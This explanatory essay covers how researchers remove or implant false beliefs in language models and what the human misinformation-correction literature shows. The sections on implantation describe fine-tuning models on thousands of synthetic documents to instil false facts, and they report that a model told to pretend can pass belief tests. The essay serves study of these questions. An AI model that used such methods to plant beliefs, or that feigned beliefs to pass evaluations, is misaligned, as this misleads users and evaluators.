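# Can removing a false belief from a language model make it stronger elsewhere?

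## What would it mean to remove a false belief from a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do tools that write software. The models learn about the world from enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, and some of that text is wrong. A model can therefore repeat a false claim, or rely on it in tasks where nobody asks about it. Developers can remove such a claim in several ways. They usually check the result by asking the model about the claim directly, which doesn't show whether its other behaviour has changed.

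Suppose a model has learned that cakes bake at 450 °F (232 °C), when most need about 350 °F (177 °C). When users ask for the right temperature, the model gives the false figure in 90% of its answers. When they ask it to write a cake program for a smart oven, without naming a temperature, 30% of the programs set the oven to 450 °F. The developer then trains the model on the true figure, and false answers to the direct question fall to 5%. The developer would still have to test the oven programs separately to find out how many set the oven to 450 °F after the training.

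### How a model holds a claim

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, describes a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could follow. After "Bake the sponge cake at", it might give "350" a probability of 0.7 and "180" a probability of 0.1, and spread the rest over thousands of other continuations. To produce a long answer or a page of code, the program picks one continuation, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities add up to 1, so training that lowers the probability of one continuation must raise the probability of others.

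The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a computer goes through real text and shifts the weights slightly to raise the probability the model gives to each word that actually came next. The error is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 3 for a probability of 0.05. The association between baking cakes and 350 °F is stored in weights that also serve many other purposes, not as an entry in a table of facts.

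Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions, and to add or change facts. It changes the weights to fit the examples, which can also affect other tasks to varying degrees. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that fine-tuning models on liberal and conservative conversations produced a political shift that weakened as questions moved away from the trained topics, though it still affected a separate task that measured gender bias. A gap like the one between 90% of direct answers and 30% of oven programs is therefore unsurprising.

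In this field, a model believes a claim if it consistently answers, reasons and acts as if the claim were true. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, use the word in this behavioural sense, which assumes nothing about experience. Some evidence supports using the word this way. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 16 requests about each of 500 cases in three subjects. In the medical cases, models had to estimate the chance that a patient had kidney disease, decide whether to order a test, and accept or refuse bets on the result. The researchers inferred a single number, a degree of belief, from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put responses in the right order in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons. Weaker models were much less predictable.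 The study tested judgements under uncertainty, not facts that someone had trained into the models, and it left open whether models have beliefs in any deeper sense.

Other work gives reasons for caution about inferring a model's beliefs from its answers. Model beliefs shift with context far more than those of people or animals, according to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025). A model can also pass simple belief tests by pretending. In *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, a model told to pretend that a false claim was true scored 100% on all four of the belief tests in use at the time. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) reports that models which reliably correct a false premise in a direct question often leave the same premise uncorrected when it is part of a routine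 task. If a model writes an oven program "for a cake at 450 °F" because a user asked for one, that is weak evidence that it believes the figure. This is why the request in the invented case leaves out the temperature.

### Five ways to remove a belief

Correction training teaches the true claim in place of the false one. The developer fine-tunes the cake model on questions with the answer "350 °F", or on recipes and articles that use the right figure. This raises the probability of "350" in text that resembles the examples. It gives no direct signal about other kinds of text, such as oven code, and it may leave the old preference in place beneath the new answer. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found that an old preference survived when they trained in the opposite direction, from true to false. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, a model whose weights anyone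 can download, on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The model then wrote wrong answers of its own, but it still gave a true option a higher probability than a false one when the researchers offered it both. They note that, from the model's side, a true update that contradicts its earlier training is no different from a falsehood. A corrected model could therefore plausibly answer "350" while still preferring "450" underneath, though their experiment did not test that. For most of the 12 news events they tried, the new version outranked the old one inside the model when the training text described a world in which the new version was true. Examples written under a bare order to assert the new version worked less well.

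Unlearning is training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge, with or without replacing it. The best-known technique, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the model's weights to make the text of the false documents less probable. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) report in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that this can badly damage a model's general ability, so developers often train the model at the same time on material they want it to retain. *PreUnlearn* (2026) notes that knowledge outside the target can still be harmed. Other methods, also called unlearning, train the model to reply "I don't know" or to give an invented answer. Ren and colleagues class these as suppression, because the model may still encode what it no longer states, and they describe growing doubt about whether gradient ascent does more than suppress knowledge.

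Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for a stricter goal, which is to produce a model practically indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without the unwanted documents. A model that refuses to discuss baking temperatures fails this standard, because a model that had never read the false documents would answer the question, most likely with 350 °F.

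Direct editing calculates a change to selected weights instead of training the model on many examples. ROME, an early editor described in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), finds the layer where the model retrieves a fact about the subject of a sentence. It then computes a small change to one block of weights so that the model retrieves a different fact for the same subject. The edit is exact for that fact, but ROME has no explicit safeguard for other facts in the same block. Later editors added safeguards, but according to *ALOE* (2026), an edit can still disturb other facts about the same subject or fail to update facts that follow from the new one. In the cake model, an edit from 450 to 350 might fix the temperature but leave the short baking time that went with 450. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) uses the term "superficial editing" for cases where the output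 matches the target but the model cannot reason from the new fact.

Developers can also filter out the false documents before training, which leaves nothing to remove if the filter catches everything. *DETER* (2026) rates filtering as much more durable than later unlearning when someone deliberately fine-tunes a model to bring a subject back, but adds that a model can still learn something about the subject even after careful selection. One reason is that removing particular examples is easier than removing everything that teaches the same thing, a distinction that Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) set out in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. If a developer drops a thousand articles that give 450 °F but misses a few hundred recipes that do the same, the new model may still pick up the figure. Filtering also can't correct an existing model, so the developer has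 to train again from the beginning, which is far too expensive to do for each falsehood.

An instruction in the prompt, such as "cakes bake at 350 °F, so ignore any other figure", changes only the text from which the model computes its next word. The weights stay the same, so the old behaviour returns when the instruction is removed. Sutradhar and Roger placed false facts in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small model with downloadable weights. When the model went along with a false fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source. On simple questions, it used the fact as its own knowledge only 9% of the time. A model would accept a true fact in the prompt more readily, but whatever belief its weights already encode would remain.

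### Why researchers implant false beliefs

A falsehood that a model learned from the web is hard to study. Developers often keep their pretraining data private, so outsiders can't tell which documents the falsehood came from, and there is no copy of the model trained on everything except those documents. Researchers get around this by teaching a model a falsehood themselves and then trying to remove it. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) calls this design "learn-then-unlearn".

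The most thorough method for implanting a belief uses synthetic documents, which are texts written by another language model. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to implant 24 false facts, including the cake claim. They began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true, including background and consequences. A language model then listed types of document, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, generated ideas for specific documents of each type, and wrote, criticised and revised them. The researchers mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, to predict the text of both. Without the web pages and a marker at the head of each synthetic document, the model tended to bring up the implanted claim in answer to unrelated questions.

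The belief implanted by these documents also affected tasks that did not repeat the claim's wording. The researchers asked the trained model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance costs, which depend on how hot the ovens run. Its answers tended to follow the implanted figure. Putting the claim in the prompt had a similar effect, but prompted models often abandoned the claim when challenged. Direct editing mostly failed to make the claim affect these tasks. Even when trained on synthetic documents, models held claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, less firmly. Because an implanted falsehood can affect tasks such as the oven code, researchers studying removal can check whether that effect remains afterwards.

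Implanting a false belief also supplies the missing comparison, a copy of the model from before it trained on the false documents. The researcher can see how often that copy sets an oven to 450 °F for reasons unrelated to the implanted claim. This comparison is imperfect because training on the documents may change more than the one belief. Sutradhar and Roger found that models with a single implanted fact got worse at telling real people and places from invented ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which also used a false cake-baking fact, found traces of such training in the model's internal activity. A better comparison is a copy trained on the same number of documents giving the true temperature.

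An implanted belief may also be easier to remove than a natural one. In models that handle both images and text, *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that unlearning destroyed knowledge from fine-tuning much more quickly than knowledge from pretraining. A method that removes a recently implanted belief about cakes might do little against a misconception repeated on millions of web pages.

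### Four possible outcomes

Clean removal means that the corrected model behaves like one that never learned the falsehood, in oven programs as well as in direct answers. Residual influence is any effect of the falsehood that remains by the same comparison. A rebound means that the falsehood has more influence, on some measure, than it would have had without the removal. Displacement is the shift of probability from the suppressed answer to other answers, and it can occur with any of the other three. In the cake model, false direct answers fell by 85 percentage points. The model may have replaced them with the intended answer, "350 °F", with a new error such as "400 °F", or with the old error in other units, "232 °C". A count of answers containing "450" would miss that last case.

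If the share of oven programs using 450 °F stays at 30% after the correction, that suggests residual influence, since the training changed the model's stated answer but not its programs. A fall to 12% suggests that the correction partly carried over to the programs. It might even be clean removal, if a copy of the model that never saw the false documents also uses 450 °F in about 12% of its programs. If that copy does so in only 2%, some influence remains. If many of the other programs set the oven to 232 °C, which is the same temperature, part of the fall is displacement. A rise to 42% suggests a rebound.

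None of these readings is reliable without comparison models. A rebound is measured against what would have happened without the removal, and the 30% from before the correction is not enough to establish that, because any further training can change the figure. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained some models on true statements alone and found that two of them answered every direct question correctly but still got most decisions wrong. The cake developer therefore needs another copy of the model that holds the false belief and receives replay, which is further training of equal length on text that never mentions baking temperatures. If that copy also reaches 42%, the correction did not cause the rise. If it falls to 15%, a corrected model that stayed at 30% has rebounded. Even if nothing had changed, comparing 100 programs from before the correction with 100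 from after it would show a gap of 12 points or more by chance about once in 13 tries.

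## Do people go on using a falsehood after they accept a correction?

People who read a false report, then read and remember a correction, may still draw on the report when explaining something else. Psychologists have studied this since at least the 1970s and call it the continued influence effect. It is the human counterpart of residual influence in a model, and the clearest experiments measure it in the same way, by comparison with people who never read the falsehood. Across experiments, the results range from a correction hardly changing people's reasoning to it removing every trace of the falsehood that the researchers could detect.

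### The warehouse fire

The classic experiment uses a story that the psychologists Wilkes and Leatherbarrow introduced in 1988, about a fire in a stationery warehouse. Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, gave a version of it to 61 students at the University of Michigan. (Later work usually cites their 1994 journal article.) Each student read a booklet of 13 short messages at their own pace. In the story, a security guard smells smoke and raises the alarm. The fire captain suggests that a short circuit in the wiring of a closet started the fire. In the fifth message, a police investigator passes on reports that the closet held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. Later messages describe thick, oily smoke, explosions, and toxic fumes that put two firefighters in hospital. In the eleventh message, the same investigator reports that the closet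 had been empty. The booklet ends by listing the warehouse's actual contents, mostly paper, school supplies and photocopiers, and reporting that the storage hall has burned out.

One group of students read this version. A second group read the same story without the correction; the eleventh message instead said that the firefighters had left hospital. A third group read a version in which the closet was empty from the start and a shop across the street sold the paint and gas cylinders. This group showed whether students would mention paint and gas later just because they had read about them somewhere in the story.

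After reading, the students wrote down what they remembered and what they thought was responsible for the fire. After ten minutes on an unrelated task, they answered ten questions about facts in the messages and ten that required an inference, such as "What could have caused the explosions?" Finally, they answered two questions about whether they had noticed any correction or contradiction. A coder who did not know which group each student was in counted the inferences that fitted the discredited cause. These included mentions of oil, paint, gas, cylinders or carelessness, and mentions of the closet that did not indicate it was empty.

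Students who had read the correction made 3.40 such inferences on average, and students who had not made 3.88, a difference that chance could easily produce. Yet 80% of the corrected students recalled the correction. The third group, which read about the shop, made 1.13. This group provides a necessary baseline, because a person can blame carelessness for a fire without having read about paint in a closet. The evidence for continued influence is the gap between 3.40 and 1.13.

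The students may have decided that paint made the smoke oily before they read the correction, and then failed to revise that conclusion. Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, had already tested this explanation with 64 other students. One group read the correction in the next message, before the story mentioned the oily smoke or the explosions, and another read it six messages later. A control group learned from the start that the closet was empty. Students who read the early correction averaged 4.0 inferences consistent with the paint and gas, compared with 3.5 for the late correction and 1.3 for the control group. More than 90% of the corrected students recalled the correction, and excluding the others did not change the pattern. Many students had apparently used the paint in their inferences after learning that it was never there.

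The story has a weakness, though, because oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes fit paint and gas cylinders better than envelopes and pencils. A sensible reader could accept that the investigator had corrected the report and still suspect that something like paint was in the building. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) reduced this problem by rewriting the other details so that they pointed less towards the false cause.

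### What a direct question misses

When Johnson and Seifert asked the 1993 students directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13.1% blamed the paint and gas. Most named another cause, such as faulty wiring or arson, or left the answer blank. Yet 64.5% mentioned the paint and gas somewhere in their answers as if they had been present. Both figures cover all three groups, so the gap is not specific to students who had read a correction, but it does show how much a question about a single cause can miss. Someone can blame the wiring for the fire and the paint for the explosions without contradiction, because a spark can ignite paint, but the question records only the cause they consider the main one.

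Asking participants to rate their belief in a false claim also affects the belief being measured. The rating exposes even the control group to the claim, and it reminds corrected participants that they have seen a fact-check. For this reason, Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, put their inference questions before their direct ratings of belief. An inference question, such as one about what caused an explosion, doesn't remind participants of the fact-check, so they have to think of the correction themselves.

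Inference questions are harder to interpret, however, because an answer that mentions carelessness may have nothing to do with the false report. These studies therefore need a control group and a consistent scoring guide. Direct questions can also detect the effect. Connor Desai and Reimers cite earlier studies that found continued influence in people's ratings of belief.

### How much influence remains

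Across published studies, falsehoods still have a small effect on average after they are corrected. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and concluded that corrections do not entirely eliminate the effect of a falsehood. The remaining effect was a correlation of −0.05, which accounts for about a quarter of 1% of the variation in people's responses and was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). The effect also varied widely. Corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview or came from the source of the original falsehood. They worked less well when the falsehood had a credible source or when people had met it several times.

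Chan and Albarracín's 2023 meta-analysis of false claims about science was much less encouraging. After the researchers corrected some coding errors, the average effect of debunking was d = 0.11, or 0.11 standard deviations, which was too close to zero to rule out chance. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that this result came from averaging two different quantities. If a false report raises belief from 10 to 70 on a 100-point scale and a correction lowers it to 40, the correction has removed 30 points and left 30. The meta-analysis counted the part removed as positive and the part left over as negative, so a correction that removed half of the added belief would score zero.

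Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, used the same data to measure correction and persistence separately. Corrections lowered belief by 0.48 standard deviations, and persistence was 0.39 standard deviations. Chan and Albarracin (2025), in their *Reply to* Butler and colleagues, used a different statistical model and estimated the drop in belief at 0.39. They said they had never meant to suggest that corrections do nothing. They defended pooling the two measures partly because only 28% of the experiments included both. They also saw signs that researchers who study corrections leave failed corrections unpublished, while researchers who study persistence leave out cases in which little persisted. Pooling the two kinds of study might balance these biases.

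The data support the conclusion that corrections of scientific claims usually work in part. Simmons warns against quoting any of these averages, however, because the underlying studies differ so much. Adding 0.48 to 0.39 and concluding that corrections remove 55% of a false belief would also be wrong, since most of the experiments supplied only one of the two numbers. An earlier meta-analysis by Chan and colleagues found much larger correction effects, between 1.14 and 1.33, and the choice of studies clearly affects the answer.

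Experiments that use invented stories may also understate how hard it is to correct what people already believe. In *How to Unring the Bell*, Walter and Murphy found that corrections had a moderate effect overall but worked less well on real-world misinformation than on falsehoods made up for an experiment. Similarly, false beliefs that a model acquired naturally may be harder to correct than implanted ones.

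In some experiments, corrections remove nearly all of a falsehood's effect. *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with about 300 people in each. Participants read 27 statements about a man called John, one of which was damaging. Depending on the experiment, it was that John had an affair with his best friend's wife, kicked his dog in the head, or cut down his neighbours' chestnut tree. Some participants later read that he had not done it. Others read a harmless statement instead of the damaging one.

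The researchers scored reliance on the accusation from 0 to 7. Without a retraction, the accusation of an affair raised the score by 3.69 points over the harmless statement. After a retraction, the difference was only 0.23 points, which chance could explain. For the chestnut tree, the difference fell from 3.74 points to 0.02. Only the accusation about the dog still had a clear effect after it was retracted, 0.49 of its original 4.22 points, or about 12%. The other two retractions may not have worked completely, since further tests could not rule out a small remaining effect. But all three worked much better than the correction about the warehouse fire, which changed the number of inferences very little.

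### Why a corrected claim keeps its influence

One explanation is that a correction leaves a gap in the story. Readers of the warehouse reports know that there were explosions and oily smoke, and a bare denial removes the only explanation for them. The results from the group that read about the shop fit this account. When asked, 80% of those students correctly recalled that the shop sold paint and gas, but they seldom used this to explain the fire. Remembering the paint and gas was not enough to fill the gap, because the story also had to give them a part in causing the fire.

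If the gap is the problem, filling it should help. Johnson and Seifert tested this in 1993 with 81 other students. Some read that the closet was empty and learned nothing more about the cause. Others read the same correction, then a report that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and suspicious steel drums. Another group read about the rags but was never told of paint or gas in the closet.

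| What students read | Inferences that fit paint and gas | Inferences that fit arson | Direct mentions of paint and gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then a bare denial | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then a denial and evidence of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Evidence of arson only | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The bare denial had almost no effect on the inferences. When students read evidence of arson, their inferences about paint and gas fell most of the way to the level of students who had never read about them, and they inferred arson instead. The rags could explain the fierce flames, so students no longer needed the paint. But these students still mentioned the paint and gas directly 3.25 times on average, compared with 0.29 among students who had never read about them.

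The design also can't rule out that competition between the two causes produced part of the fall, because no group read about both the arson and the paint without a denial. Evidence of arson might have drawn answers away from the paint even if nobody had corrected the earlier report. The experiments about John don't fully fit the gap account either. The researchers deliberately included a related fact in each story, such as a visit to the vet for the dog's head injury or a river view now clear of the neighbours' tree. A retraction left both facts unexplained, but only the story about the dog showed continued influence.

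A second possible explanation is that people fail to recall the correction when they answer a question. Ecker and colleagues say a familiar claim can come to mind automatically when a question touches on it, while recalling the correction takes effort. A question about toxic fumes might make people think of paint at once, and remember that the closet was empty only on reflection, if at all. Nearly all the students in the 1992 experiment recalled the correction, but they did so when summarising the story or answering a question about corrections. It may still not have occurred to them when they were explaining the fumes.

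The evidence from reminders is compatible with this account. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* reports an experiment that tracked readers' eye movements. When readers got an explicit reminder of the original claim along with the retraction, the claim influenced them less afterward and they recalled the retraction better. The reminder may have made the retraction easier to remember later. It may also have helped readers notice the conflict between the two reports and rebuild their understanding of the event.

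A third account is that people remember both the claim and the correction but never fully work the correction into their picture of what happened. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) tested this account with 435 people. Participants read that a waterworks had shut down because of dead fish in a river, and that a pharmaceutical company had illegally dumped chemicals there. A later paragraph retracted the accusation. Immediately after the accusation, and again after the retraction, participants answered nine questions on topics such as the health risk and the likely legal consequences. Their answers showed how far they relied on the accusation to make sense of events at each point. After a 45-minute delay, they rated six statements that fitted the accusation.

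Some participants learned whether the people making the claims were reliable journalists or unreliable bloggers before reading the claims, while others learned this only after answering the questions about each claim. Credibility affected the final ratings only when participants knew about it in advance. If continued influence depended only on what people retrieve at the end, the late information should have mattered too, since everyone had it well before the final ratings. How people understood the event just after the retraction also predicted how much they later agreed with the accusation, with a correlation of 0.57. Part of that correlation is expected, because both sets of questions measured agreement with the same accusation. The timing result is better evidence against explanations that rely on retrieval alone.

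The simplest explanation is that some people don't believe the correction. The experiments usually check whether people remember a correction, which is different from accepting it. A reader who thinks the investigator's second report is no more reliable than the first can reasonably keep giving the first some weight. The study of the dead fish supports this to a degree, since a credible journalist's retraction reduced agreement with the accusation more than an unreliable blogger's did. Participants' measured understanding of the event did not account for all of that effect, so failure to integrate a correction can't be the whole explanation. *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits* also reports that people believed corrections more when the source had expertise and integrity.

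Connor Desai and Reimers tried to make corrections more believable by explaining how the falsehood arose. A bare correction doesn't explain why anyone reported paint, so readers might be unsure which report to trust. In their first experiment, 365 people read the warehouse story as a series of tweets. Some corrections attributed the false report to a deliberate lie, some to an honest mistake, and others simply called it false. Adding an explanation didn't detectably improve the corrections, either in that experiment or in a second one that added a story about a van crash. The falsehood had much less continued influence in the van story than in the warehouse story. Doubt about the falsehood's origin therefore probably isn't the main reason people keep using it, though they may distrust a correction for other reasons.

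These accounts are compatible. A reader who half believes a correction has less reason to work it into the story, and a correction left out of the story may be harder to recall. Together, the experiments give fairly good evidence that people can remember a correction and still reason from the falsehood. They give weaker evidence about people who fully accept a correction, because few experiments measured acceptance separately.

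### Better corrections and the passage of time

The most useful thing to add to a denial is another explanation of the same facts. For many public falsehoods there is no alternative cause like the petrol-soaked rags, but a correction can still explain why the claim is wrong. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, cite several studies in which such detailed refutations worked better than a bare label of "false". The order of myth and fact seems to matter much less. In the first of their own four experiments, 588 people read an article that cast doubt on human-caused climate change and then a correction. Some saw the myth first, some saw the fact first, and some saw only the fact. Their average scores for the accuracy of their climate views were 3.54, 3.64 and 3.50 out of 5, respectively. People who saw the myth first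 gave a lower estimate of the scientific consensus, about 77% against 88 or 89% in the other groups, but that estimate came from a single question.

The effect of even a good correction may fade. People gradually forget details of what they read, including whether it was corrected, while the claim still feels familiar. Ecker and colleagues describe an earlier study that followed people for up to three weeks. Belief in the false claims stayed below its pre-correction level throughout, even among elderly participants, so the corrections did not backfire. Over one week, however, people retained confirmations of true claims better than corrections of false ones. *Time is the Fire*, which surveyed 6,983 people more than once across two experiments, found that fact-checks changed beliefs immediately, but notes that their influence often diminishes quickly.

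Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections were less effective when time had passed between the falsehood and the correction. In the 1992 warehouse experiment, correcting the report in the next message worked no better than correcting it six messages later, but those messages were only minutes apart. Most laboratory studies also test people soon after the correction, often in the same session (about 50 minutes in the 1992 experiment). Their results may be a poor guide to what people will believe a month later.

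### Retracted papers

Scientists have the same problem with retracted papers. A journal can retract a paper after finding fraud or a serious error, to warn researchers not to rely on its findings. Chan and Jones (2017), in *Countering False Beliefs*, discuss retractions together with other corrections of scientific misinformation. Researchers still cite some retracted papers as if their findings stood, and some published meta-analyses still include the results of retracted trials.

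A researcher can measure this by collecting the articles that cite a paper after its retraction and reading the sentence around each citation. Some will mention the retraction or use the paper as an example of misconduct. Many of the people who wrote the rest may never have seen the retraction, so their citations may not show that a corrected claim still influences them. They might have saved a copy of the paper years earlier, or submitted their own article before the notice appeared. In the warehouse experiments, by contrast, every corrected student read the correction and the researchers checked who remembered it. Retractions are also not random, and citations to most papers decline over time anyway, so a fair count would compare retracted papers with others of the same age and field.

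The effect of a retraction on a meta-analysis is easier to calculate. Suppose that four small trials each find that a drug lowers blood pressure by 2 points, and one large trial finds 10. If the large trial carries as much weight as the other four together, the average is 6 points. If the journal retracts the large trial, anyone can repeat the calculation without it and get 2. Including the trial therefore raised the published average by 4 points, though the calculation doesn't show whether any doctor relied on it. If the meta-analysis appeared before the retraction, its authors did not ignore a correction. Their conclusion stays in print after the trial supporting it has been retracted, much as a reader might keep an inference about oily smoke after learning that the closet was empty.

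## Do corrections ever make people believe the falsehood more?

A correction backfires when people believe a falsehood more strongly after it than they did before, or more strongly than they would have without it. This is a stronger claim than continued influence, which only requires that a correction fail to remove all of the falsehood's influence. After two political scientists reported the backfire effect in 2010, people often cited it as a reason to leave misinformation alone. Larger experiments then mostly failed to find it. A few positive results remain, and the one that most resembles a rebound in a language model involves claims that nobody had corrected.

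Researchers distinguish two versions of the effect. In the worldview version, a correction threatens someone's political or moral outlook, and the person responds by defending the falsehood. In the familiarity version, the correction has to repeat the falsehood to deny it, and the repetition makes the falsehood seem truer.

### Weapons in Iraq

*When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) made the worldview version famous. In its experiments, students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read mock news articles. In the first experiment, in autumn 2005, 130 students read about a campaign speech in which President George W. Bush said there had been a risk of Saddam Hussein passing weapons to terrorists. For some students, chosen at random, the article also described a CIA report that concluded Iraq had no stockpiles of illicit weapons when the United States invaded in 2003,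 and no programme to produce them. All the students then rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that Iraq had such weapons but Saddam had hidden or destroyed them just before the troops arrived.

Among the 33 conservatives, 32% of those who read the article without the correction agreed with the statement, compared with 64% of those who read it with the correction. Among the other 97 students, agreement was 22% without the correction and 13% with it. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people who encounter an unwelcome fact think up objections to it, and may end up with more reasons for their belief than before. They doubted that distrust of the media explained the result, because a reader who distrusts a correction should ignore it and keep the same opinion.

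The study rightly compared students who read the correction with similar students who didn't. But it had very few conservatives, and the gap would have disappeared if about four of those who read the correction had answered differently. The statement was also hard to answer because it combined a weapons programme, large stockpiles and their last-minute disappearance. The correction mentioned that Saddam had decided in the 1990s to destroy known stockpiles, so a hurried reader might have found "hide or destroy" more plausible without becoming surer that the weapons existed in 2003.

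Nyhan and Reifler ran a second round with 197 students in spring 2006, using a shorter statement about the weapons. This time the correction made conservatives less likely to believe in them. The researchers suggested that conservatives may have come to care less about the war, that the Bush administration had moved away from the weapons as its justification, and that the new wording may have been less ambiguous. A correction of the claim that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue did backfire. Agreement among 60 conservatives was 36% without the correction and 67% with it. A third correction addressed a claim the researchers expected to appeal to liberals, that Bush had banned stem cell research. It lowered belief among centrists and conservatives and had no detectable effect on liberals.

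One more experiment, mentioned in a footnote, used a claim from a Michael Moore film about the war in Afghanistan and had no significant results. In all, two of the five experiments showed a backfire effect, and the better known of the two produced the opposite result when the researchers repeated it with changes.

### Fifty-two issues

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2016; journal version 2019), Wood and Porter tested the worldview version on a much larger scale, in five experiments covering 52 issues and more than 10,100 people. The participants, recruited through a website for small paid tasks, read misleading statements by politicians from both main American parties. Some of the false claims stood alone and others were part of a longer news article, according to Flynn and Li's summary of the same title. The corrections drew on neutral government sources.

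Wood and Porter expected some corrections to backfire. Porter told the journalism institute Poynter (2016) that they had picked the issues on that assumption. Wood said they had used the most controversial politicians and statements they could, at the height of the presidential primaries. Yet no correction in the final paper backfired. An earlier draft reported one exception, a correction about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, but that effect disappeared when the question was simpler.

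People's politics made some difference. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly moved beliefs towards the facts on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. On each group's remaining issues, corrections had no reliable effect, which does not show that anyone's false belief grew stronger. Flynn and Li suggest that most people avoid the mental effort of arguing against a correction. If so, people may seldom think of the objections that Nyhan and Reifler had in mind.

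This evidence outweighs the original result because the samples were far larger and the issues were ones on which people had strong reason to be defensive. A 2017 study, *Processing political misinformation*, also found no worldview backfire in either of its two experiments. Belief in the false claims stayed lower after an explanation than before it. But these studies mainly measured belief in the corrected claims, so they can't establish whether a correction ever makes a falsehood more influential in other judgements, such as guesses about the cause of an event.

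### Repeating a myth in order to deny it

The familiarity version starts from the illusory truth effect, the well-established finding that people are more likely to believe a statement they have met before. A leaflet denying that a vaccine alters DNA has to mention the two together, so it could do harm if readers later remember the pairing and forget the denial. The most cited evidence is an unpublished 2007 study, in which people who read a leaflet of "myths versus facts" about vaccines had less favourable attitudes to vaccines than people who never saw it. Its results are hard to check because no preprint is available.

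Pluviano and colleagues published a similar result in 2017, from an experiment with 120 people. A week after reading vaccine myths next to the corresponding facts, participants believed more strongly than a control group in vaccine side effects and in a link between vaccines and autism. They were also less willing to vaccinate. FORRT's *Misinformation lingers in memory*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat this study, and that attempt failed.

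*Correcting vaccine misinformation* (Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson, 2023) repeated the test on 380 people in the UK, using the original study's materials. One group read ten myths, each followed by a fact. Others saw either charts comparing the risks of diseases and vaccines or photographs of sick children, and a control group read unrelated advice on safer healthcare. The researchers added a group that read only the myths, each labelled as a myth. If repetition alone can make a correction backfire, it should have done so in this group, which read the false claims and almost nothing to replace them. The researchers measured each outcome with seven questions instead of one.

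No group ended up with stronger false beliefs than the control group, either immediately or a week later. Right after reading, people who read myths with facts were less worried about side effects and less inclined to believe in the autism link. After a week, both differences were smaller and no longer met the study's threshold for significance. The researchers also found no backfire among parents, among the third of participants most concerned about vaccines, or on the questions from the original study. They could have missed a small effect, although their sample was three times the size of the original study's.

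None of the materials detectably changed people's willingness to vaccinate, even when they changed beliefs about side effects and autism. A correction can therefore reduce belief in the claim it addresses without visibly affecting a related decision.

### How noise can look like backfire

If corrections seldom backfire, the use of small subgroups partly explains why early studies found that they did. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues report in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (2022) that the worldview backfire effect has appeared only in subgroups, and that these subgroups have varied from study to study. A researcher who divides participants by party, then by strength of opinion, then by how much they care about an issue has several opportunities to find a difference due only to chance.

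Measuring a belief with a single question adds to the problem, because someone may answer 6 out of 10 today and 4 next week without having changed their mind. Averaging over several questions reduces this variation. In an earlier review of 31 studies, members of the same team found that half of the 72 measures were single questions, but these accounted for 81% of the reported backfire effects.

Other studies lacked a suitable comparison. Ecker and colleagues say that many reports of familiarity backfire show only a correction's effect fading, with belief returning towards its starting level. Comparing belief with its starting level can also mislead, because belief may rise without any correction. In the 2022 study by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, people who only rated false claims twice, three weeks apart, believed them slightly more the second time.

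Counting the people who moved in the wrong direction is especially misleading. Imagine 90 people whose belief in a false claim is exactly 5 out of 10. Each time a researcher asks, a third of them say 4, a third say 5 and a third say 6, at random. The researcher asks everyone twice. In one version of the experiment nothing happens between the two questions, and in the other a correction lowers everyone's belief by one point.

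| Between the two questions | Answer rises | Answer stays the same | Answer falls | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 people | 30 people | 30 people | 0 |
| A correction that works on everyone | 10 people | 20 people | 60 people | −1 |
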